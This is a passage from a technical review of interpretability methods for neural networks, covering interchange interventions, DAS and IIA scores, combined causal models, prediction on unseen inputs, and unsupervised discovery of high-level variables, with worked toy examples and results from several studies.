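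One of their tests used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on a logic task with the answer

$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$$

The experiment started with a deliberately uninformative hypothesis that contains only the answer $o_5$. At an early site, DAS found a match with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph then split the inputs into two groups, according to whether $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was true or false. IIA was high within each group and low between them.

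We would expect this if the site holds only $o_3$. If $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false in both the base and the source, the answer equals $o_3$, so swapping either has the same effect. If it is true in both, the answer is true whatever $o_3$ is. Errors occur only when the base and source come from different groups and the source's $o_3$ is false. With each of the three statements true half of the time, that gives an IIA of 81%, close to the measured value. The split therefore suggests a missing variable, $o_4 = o_1 \wedge o_2$. Li, Tan and colleagues added it, repeated the procedure and found that $o_4$ splits in turn into $o_1$ and $o_2$. They conclude that the model uses $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$ and not the equivalent $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$.

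Another test examined the hypothesis that the language model Gemma 2 finds an item in a list by storing its position. The prompt contains ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. Interchange interventions matched the hypothesis for only 24% of the pairs of inputs, and these successes were concentrated in the first three positions and the last.

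Selecting inputs because they passed guarantees a high score on those inputs, so the result means little until it predicts something about new ones. Li, Tan and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. A simple rule based on position picked out inputs with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used the model's internal features reached 98%. This is good evidence that the boundary between the groups is real, and it lets researchers tell in advance whether the explanation applies to an input.

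But the algorithm isn't always right about a group of inputs with a perfect score. If we test algorithm 2 at $h_1$ in network A, two inputs are connected exactly when they have the same value of $c - a$. The graph then splits into 19 groups, one for each value from $-9$ to 9, and the IIA within every group is 100%. The eighty inputs with $c = a + 2$ are one of these groups. Algorithm 2 is wrong about network A everywhere, but only interchanges between groups reveal the error, so a report should include those failures.

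A group of inputs may also be too uniform to test anything. In network D, which keeps a spare copy of $S$, algorithm 1 has an IIA of 53% at $h_1$ alone, but swaps between two inputs succeed in both directions only if the inputs have the same $S$. The largest group is therefore the hundred inputs with $S = 9$, and every swap within it replaces a 9 with a 9.

Li, Tan and colleagues found something like this in Llama 3.1, with a direction that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swaps between cities that share a language aren't supposed to change the answer, but someone who saw only the 98% would have concluded that the direction held the language. Li, Tan and colleagues interpret the groups as a sign that the learned representation had collapsed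 into a few clusters, which seems right.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, allow different algorithms for different inputs. Their main example is the addition task, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to solve it perfectly. DAS could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. Between those layers, every partial sum fitted some of the swaps, and $a + b$ fitted better than $b + c$ or $a + c$. Pîslar and colleagues suspect this is because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has no access to the third while it processes the second.

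No single algorithm describes such a middle layer well, so they build a combined model, which might use $a + b$ for some inputs and $b + c$ for others. They assign inputs that fit none of the candidates to a trivial model that computes the whole sum in one step. The trivial model is always right but explains nothing, so they report both the IIA and the share of inputs that get a non-trivial explanation. Demanding a higher IIA usually lowers that share.

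Combining algorithms increased the share of inputs explained most when the required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was between 90% and 100%. On a logic task with 64 inputs, single algorithms explained at most about half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while two combinations of algorithms explained 75% and 88%. At an IIA of 80%, a single algorithm explained all 64.

Part of this gain probably comes from the freedom to choose which inputs each algorithm is scored on. A greedy search assigns inputs to algorithms one at a time according to how well they fit, and each algorithm's score comes from swaps among the inputs assigned to it. In network A, for example, algorithm 2 would get a perfect score on any group with a constant $c - a$. The combined model would be more convincing if a short rule decided which algorithm applies and the rule also worked on new inputs, as in the experiment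 on lists.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation can also be tested by how well it predicts the network's behavior on inputs that weren't used to find it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation. A model might use a person's profession as a stand-in for gender, or it might represent gender directly. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and only their different predictions for unfamiliar inputs can decide between them.

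Huang and colleagues used a tested abstraction to make such predictions for unfamiliar inputs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their best method swaps the variable from the new input (the source) into several inputs that the model answered correctly (the bases), then measures how well the outputs match the algorithm's. If they match, the model has probably computed the variable properly, so the method predicts a correct answer to the new input.

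They scored predictions by the chance that a correct answer ranks above a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. When they changed the language of the names in the two-name task, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The swap method still scored 0.997 at predicting which answers were right, while the model's confidence scored at most 0.767. With an unfamiliar currency in the price task, the corresponding scores were 0.856 and 0.631. Across ten kinds of change, the swap method scored highest in eight.

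The method did less well where researchers know only part of the algorithm. On multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, the known algorithm covers little more than picking an option, and the method scored 0.785 against 0.810 for confidence. A higher IIA generally went with better predictions, but the link disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some sites in early layers had a very high IIA and still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes the variables at these sites easily whether or not its final answer is right. Prediction can therefore distinguish between sites that all have nearly perfect IIA.

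Predicting a network's answers cannot replace interchange interventions. Networks A and J both add correctly on every input, so we cannot tell them apart by their answers on ordinary runs. Prediction helps when two explanations imply different answers on some input.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created that situation by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had neither property. A model could therefore learn to count or learn to check the nesting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in the training data. On new strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, some models followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A small third group used only the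 first symbol, although it didn't do so on the familiar strings.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could often tell from a model's attention on familiar strings which rule it would follow on new ones. Models whose attention singled out the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones usually followed the nesting rule. Removing one type of attention pattern made models worse at applying that rule, as expected, but removing the other type made them better at it, even though that type was just as good a sign that a model would follow the rule.

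So a prediction can be right even when the obvious causal explanation for it is wrong. The method also needed a large population of models whose behaviour on new strings was already known, and nobody has hundreds of versions of a frontier language model to compare. More worrying for anyone who relies on interventions, removing the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. These were ablations, which are cruder than swaps, but a component that seems to do nothing on the tested inputs may still matter a great deal on others.

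## Learning the high-level model when none is given

A researcher scores an interchange intervention by comparing the network's output with an algorithm's prediction, so the algorithm has to come first. Li and colleagues describe the usual procedure as proposing an algorithm and then verifying it. DAS still needs a proposed algorithm, because it learns only the alignment map. People can propose algorithms for addition because they know how to add. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* that people have no such starting point for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

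Exact access to a network still gives the result of any swap, but these results may not single out one high-level variable. Take network C, whose hidden layer copies the three digits and whose output adds them. Suppose we run all million swaps at every site and group together the source inputs that have the same effect on every base. At $h_1$ there are ten groups, one for each value of the first digit. At $h_1$ and $h_2$ together there are 19, one for each value of $a + b$, so we can find this sum from the results without guessing it first. But $h_2$ and $h_3$ together also give 19 groups, for $b + c$, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ give 19 for $a + c$. The results give us no reason to choose one of these sums over the others as the algorithm's variable. For a language model, there would also be far too many swaps to run, since a layer with 768 units has about $10^{231}$ sets of units to swap, even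 without rotations.

Learning a model therefore requires an assumption about its variables. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) warns that separating high-level variables from low-level data is hard and that conclusions about them are often not identifiable.

### Neurons that act through a few factors

Saulus and colleagues assume that neurons influence later neurons only through a small number of hidden quantities, called factors. Let network K have three early units, three late units and two factors:

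$$f_1 = h_1 + h_2, \qquad f_2 = h_2 + h_3$$

$$g_1 = f_1, \qquad g_2 = f_1 + f_2, \qquad g_3 = f_2$$

Someone who looks at the network sees only the $h$ and $g$ units. The matrix $A$ (unrelated to network A) has a 1 wherever an early unit influences a late one, with a row for each early unit and a column for each late unit. It splits into a matrix $Q$, which shows the units each factor reads, and a matrix $R$, which shows the units each factor feeds:

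$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \diamond \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = Q \diamond R^\top$$

The symbol $\diamond$ denotes matrix multiplication with "and" in place of "times" and "or" in place of "plus", so the middle entry is 1 even though $h_2$ reaches $g_2$ through both factors. The Boolean rank of $A$ is the smallest number of factors that can produce it. The low-rank assumption is that this rank is smaller than the number of neurons.

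If we knew the factors, we would already have an abstraction. The abstraction map computes each factor from the early units it depends on, and these factors are enough to compute the late layer because late units depend on early ones only through them. With $(1, 2, 3)$ in the early layer, the factors are $(3, 5)$ and the late layer is $(3, 8, 5)$. Setting $h_2$ to 7 changes the factors to $(8, 10)$ and the late layer to $(8, 18, 10)$. Replacing $h_2$ with 7 in both formulas of the factor model gives the same factors. Saulus and colleagues prove that changing the network and then computing the factors always gives the same result as making the matching change in the factor model, for every setting of the neurons and any number of layers.

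This result is weaker than it may sound. An intervention on a neuron usually changes the formula for a factor rather than setting the factor to a value. Saulus and colleagues define the allowed high-level interventions as whichever ones the neuron-level interventions produce, which makes the theorem nearly true by construction. But the result does cover networks like this one, in which both factors depend on $h_2$. Constructive abstraction excludes such networks unless someone first changes the coordinates.

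### What the anchors make unique

The factors are useful only if the network's connections determine them. Saulus and colleagues ensure this by requiring every factor to have at least one in-anchor, a neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one out-anchor, a neuron that only that factor feeds. The idea comes from topic modelling, where an anchor is a word that occurs in only one topic. In network K, $h_1$ and $g_1$ are the anchors of $f_1$, and $h_3$ and $g_3$ are those of $f_2$.

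We can read the anchors directly from $A$. A neuron that feeds several factors has all the connections of each, so its row contains other rows. The row for $h_2$ contains the rows for $h_1$ and $h_3$, neither of which contains another row. The rows that contain no smaller row belong to the in-anchors, and each shows exactly which units its factor feeds. Similarly, the columns show which units each factor reads. Saulus and colleagues prove that $A$ has only one factorisation with anchors, apart from the order of the factors.

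Network A shows what can happen without anchors. If we count the digits as variables, its connections from $(a, b, c)$ to $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One factorisation has a factor for each hidden unit ($a + b$, $c$ and $b + c$), and another has a factor for each digit. Both use three factors, which is the minimum, and neither has all the required anchors. So the theorem doesn't determine whether we should describe network A with sums or with separate digits, although a single swap distinguishes a stored sum from stored digits.

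Even with anchors, the connections show only which neurons a factor depends on and which it affects. They don't determine the factor's values, because the network could store any one-to-one recoding of $f_1$ and decode it later. If every factor is a weighted sum of neurons plus a constant, the recoding can only rescale and shift the factor, which is as harmless as storing $2S$ in place of $S$.

### Simulations, and a network that tests divisibility by 6

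The learning method, which Saulus and colleagues call UCAD, fits the connections and the formulas at the same time. It searches for factors that predict each neuron's activation well, under constraints that forbid loops, require anchors and limit the number of connections.

According to the theory, observations alone are enough to recover the graph, provided every factor is computed from at least two neurons and some standard assumptions hold, such as no hidden common causes. The theory uses interventions to define an abstraction. The training data can mix observations and interventions, and the method doesn't try to predict a neuron that an intervention has set. Adding interventions made no clear difference in one simulated setting with 64 variables and six factors, where training on observations alone scored 0.83 and training on both kinds of data scored 0.81.

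These scores pair each learned factor with a true one and average the correlations, so 1 is perfect. Saulus and colleagues generated random systems that had anchors, with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors. The average over 13 settings was 0.83 when at least one of the two steps (neurons to factors, or factors to neurons) was linear. In their comparison, randomly rotating the true or the learned factors still gave 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement over a wrong mixture of the right factors is moderate. When both steps were non-linear, the score fell to 0.63. In the smallest linear setting, weighted sums of the learned factors reproduced the true ones perfectly, but the pairwise score was only 0.88, because the method had found all the information without fully separating it into individual factors.

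They then trained five networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person would do this by checking whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. UCAD received 200,000 ordinary runs and 48,000 runs in which one neuron took a value drawn from its activations on other inputs. These are interchange interventions on single neurons with random sources, but UCAD used them without a predicted answer.

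The table shows the best match between any learned factor and each of several concepts, averaged over the five networks. The last column uses a measure that also detects non-linear relationships.

| Concept | Correlation | Non-linear measure |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

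One factor clearly tracks whether the number is even, but the evidence for the rest of the expected algorithm is poor. Every multiple of 6 is even, so a factor that held only "divisible by 2" would correlate with "divisible by 6" at 0.45. The sum of the digits did barely better than the control. Saulus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the method missed the variables or the networks use a different strategy, perhaps one that works only up to a million.

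Swaps could help decide this. In network K, changing $h_1$ from 1 to 6 raises $f_1$ from 3 to 8 and leaves $f_2$ at 5, so a researcher can use an in-anchor to set one factor without changing the other. Saulus and colleagues leave such steering experiments to future work. Researchers would still have to say what a factor means before predicting the answer, and the meanings in the table come from comparing factors with concepts people had already thought of.

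More fundamentally, these networks lack the structure the theorem needs. Every neuron in one hidden layer feeds every neuron in the next, so the matrix between two layers contains only ones. Its Boolean rank is 1, and its single factor takes the entire layer as input. To find anything finer, UCAD has to ignore weak connections, and the guarantee then applies to a simplified graph, not the network itself. The digits are also a common cause of the neurons in the first hidden layer, but they aren't among the 96 variables.

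### Concepts that change separately

Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden variables from the data they produce. Its theorems often rely on interventions on those variables. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), for example, assumes a dataset for each variable in which an intervention has changed only that variable's mechanism, though the learner doesn't need to know which variable it was. Exact access to a network doesn't supply such data, because a researcher can set any activation but can't set a high-level variable without the map that the method is supposed to find.

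A researcher can, however, change the input. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not all. Nobody has to label which ones. They assume that the model encodes concepts linearly, so that a change $\delta^c$ in the concepts moves the activations by

$$\delta^z = A_V\, \delta^c$$

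where the columns of $A_V$ are the directions of the concepts that vary. Their method learns to describe each difference $\delta^z$ with as few non-zero numbers as possible.

Network H, the small model of verb agreement, shows why this works. Its hidden layer is $(g, n)$, for gender and number. Replacing "the man" with "the woman" moves the layer by $(2, 0)$, and replacing it with "the men" moves it by $(0, 1)$. With $g$ and $n$ as the axes, each difference has only one nonzero coordinate. With any other pair of axes, at least one difference has two. So the sparsest description recovers gender and number, up to their order and scale.

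The proof requires that, for every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them change all the other concepts. With three concepts, this holds even if exactly two change in every pair, as long as all three combinations of two occur. But if two concepts always change together, no choice of axes is sparser than another, and the method can't separate them. In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always shift together. More data of the same kind would not help, as with the eighty addition inputs.

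The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, which they don't for grammatical gender. If most pairs in network H changed gender and number together, most differences would be $(2, 1)$ or $(2, -1)$, or their opposites. Axes along these two diagonals would describe most differences with a single nonzero coordinate, so the sparsest description would use the wrong axes.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, again scoring the correlation with known concepts. The gain was clearest on word pairs with two correlated concepts, only one of which changed at a time. The method scored 0.90 on these pairs, compared with 0.58 for GemmaScope, a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and 0.77 for a probe trained on labels. On more realistic text, the gain over GemmaScope was often small, for example 0.76 against 0.74 on questions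 about truthfulness and 0.62 against 0.61 on refusals, where the probe scored 0.90. The theory also assumes that the number of varying concepts is known. When the researchers gave the method more dimensions than that, its scores dropped substantially, although steering the activations towards a target concept became more accurate.

Unlike DAS, which can link gender to the verb in network H, the sparse method never uses the output. Given the two kinds of pair above, it recovers $g$ itself rather than a diagonal direction. But like a probe, it recovers $g$ even though network H doesn't use it, so the swap is still needed to learn whether the network relies on a concept.

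### Changes of coordinates that preserve an abstraction

Some concepts, like the circle of weekdays, need more than one coordinate. Two methods could find the same plane for such a concept but use different axes within it. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask which such differences matter. They start with a representation divided into blocks of coordinates and a constructive abstraction that computes each high-level variable from one block.

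They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every such abstraction exactly when it consists of an invertible change inside each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates. The researcher also has to update the record of which coordinates belong to which variable. Storing $2S$ instead of $S$ is a change inside a block, but the rotation in network B is not, because it mixes $S$ with $c$.

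Their example of a harmful change starts with two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each stored in its own variable, and replaces them with $(x_1 \oplus x_2,\ x_2)$. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the second stored bit into the first. The value written depends on the current state, so the intervention no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value. The translated intervention still gives the right outcome, but no separate part of the new representation holds $x_1$.

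A change outside this class breaks at least one possible abstraction, but not necessarily the one a researcher cares about. Suppose each block has two bits and its variable records only whether they differ. Adding a bit from the second block to both bits of the first (with $\oplus$) mixes the blocks, but it doesn't affect whether the first block's bits differ, so the variable is unchanged. The theorem is therefore stricter than necessary for someone with one particular algorithm in mind, but it is appropriate for discovery, where nobody knows yet which variables the blocks will have to encode.

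Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the result with small autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, trained on artificial data. They learned an edit in one autoencoder and transferred it to others by fitting maps between matching blocks. Four of ten additional autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to be included. In these, the error after a transferred edit was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 without an edit. This was a favourable case, because the design of the autoencoders matched the way the data were generated and labelled examples showed which block held which concept. They explain which ambiguity a discovery method can safely leave, but they take the blocks and the abstraction as given.

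### Specifying only the answers

IIA uses only the high-level model's answer after a swap. Muratore and Mathis (2026) conclude in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that researchers can specify that answer directly, without writing an algorithm that computes it.

Their specification consists of a list of possible answers for each prompt and a rule for how a swap should change the answer. In one multiple-choice prompt, the model must choose the colour of coconuts from four options labelled X, C, P and A. The variable is the position of the correct option, so the list contains the four labels in order. The rule is that the base should take the source's position. If the source's answer is its fourth option, the model should answer "A" after the swap, even if the source uses different labels.

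The source's position comes from the network's own probabilities, so no one has to specify which option is correct. Suppose the model gives C, the label in the second position, a probability of 0.70 and the other three labels 0.05 each. The four labels together get 85% of the model's probability, and the second position gets 82% of that share. Gradient descent then searches for a linear subspace that transfers these proportions from source to base.

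On *MIB*, the benchmark that includes the carry task, the method's best layer matched or beat the published DAS result in all but two of the main table's comparisons. For the carry, it reached 46% in Gemma 2, 11 points above DAS, and 64% in Llama 3.1, one point below. Much of the advantage came from more training and more prompts. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same data and training, the two performed equally well. DAS did better on questions about facts such as a city's continent, where the model spreads its probability over many answers.

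So the full algorithm contributed little on these tasks. In a closer study of the position variable, training on the benchmark's prepared pairs, with correct answers as targets, gave an IIA of 91.4%. Training on random pairs from a larger set of prompts, with the model's own answers as targets, gave 90.8%.

Training on the model's own answers helps when the model is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on 2,241 school science questions, a task for which no short algorithm exists. In the 111 test pairs where the model had answered the source question incorrectly, swapping the subspace trained on the model's own probabilities transferred that wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. An interchange intervention is about the network's state, so the network's mistakes belong in the training data.

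The subspace for position also partly generalized to labels it had not been trained on. When both prompts labeled the options with lowercase letters, every swap succeeded. When only the source used digits, 92% to 96% succeeded. When only the base used digits, fewer than half succeeded, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly. The model seems to rely partly on something outside this subspace when it has to answer with a digit.

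Muratore and Mathis also trained a controller that writes a chosen value into the subspace without a source prompt. It produced the requested answer in 94.8% of cases for multiple choice and 63.7% for the carry. Swapping from a real source prompt produced it in only 50.8% of cases for the carry, where chance is 50%, so the controller's success there is poor evidence of a carry variable.

The researcher still decides that position is a variable, how many values it has and what the answer should be for each. Those choices make up a small high-level model, even though they leave out how the network finds the position, so it would be wrong to call this discovery. For the carry, writing the list requires solving the addition, so the method saves little work. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that more than one subspace may satisfy the same specification, and that hidden pathways remain possible.

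### What takes the place of a given model

| Approach | What it assumes | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graphs (Saulus and colleagues) | Neurons act through a known number of factors with anchors | Whether the weights have this structure |
| Paired samples (Joshi and colleagues) | Linear encoding, and concepts that change separately | Variation in concepts that someone can name |
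| Blocks (Zaghw and colleagues) | Known blocks and a correct abstraction | The abstraction, by swapping whole blocks |
| Answer lists (Muratore and Mathis) | A variable, its possible answers and a rule for swaps | How much probability the list covers, and swaps on new prompts |

Exact access helps most with the factor graphs, because researchers can read the connections from the weights. If the factors are weighted sums, for example, the rank of the weight matrix between two layers can't exceed the number of factors. Researchers can calculate that rank before training anything. The assumption will often hold only approximately, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't specify how much error it tolerates.

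The assumption about paired samples is harder to check because it concerns concepts that nobody has identified. A researcher can write sentences that change sentiment and keep the topic fixed, but can't deliberately vary one unidentified concept while holding another fixed. A learned direction that merges two such concepts may therefore look like a single concept in every available pair. Linear encoding is also in dispute, as the debate over alignment maps showed.

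The uniqueness results are consistent with the finding that several algorithms can pass every test on one small network, because each result selects one answer by adding a requirement, such as anchors or sparsity, and a different requirement could select another. Learned variables can still be useful as candidates for swaps, especially because a certificate can be false when the right algorithm is missing from the list. The tests should then use inputs that were not used to learn the variables, and the researcher has to work out what the variables mean before predicting any answers. Saulus and colleagues had trouble with that step even in a network with 96 hidden neurons and a simple task.
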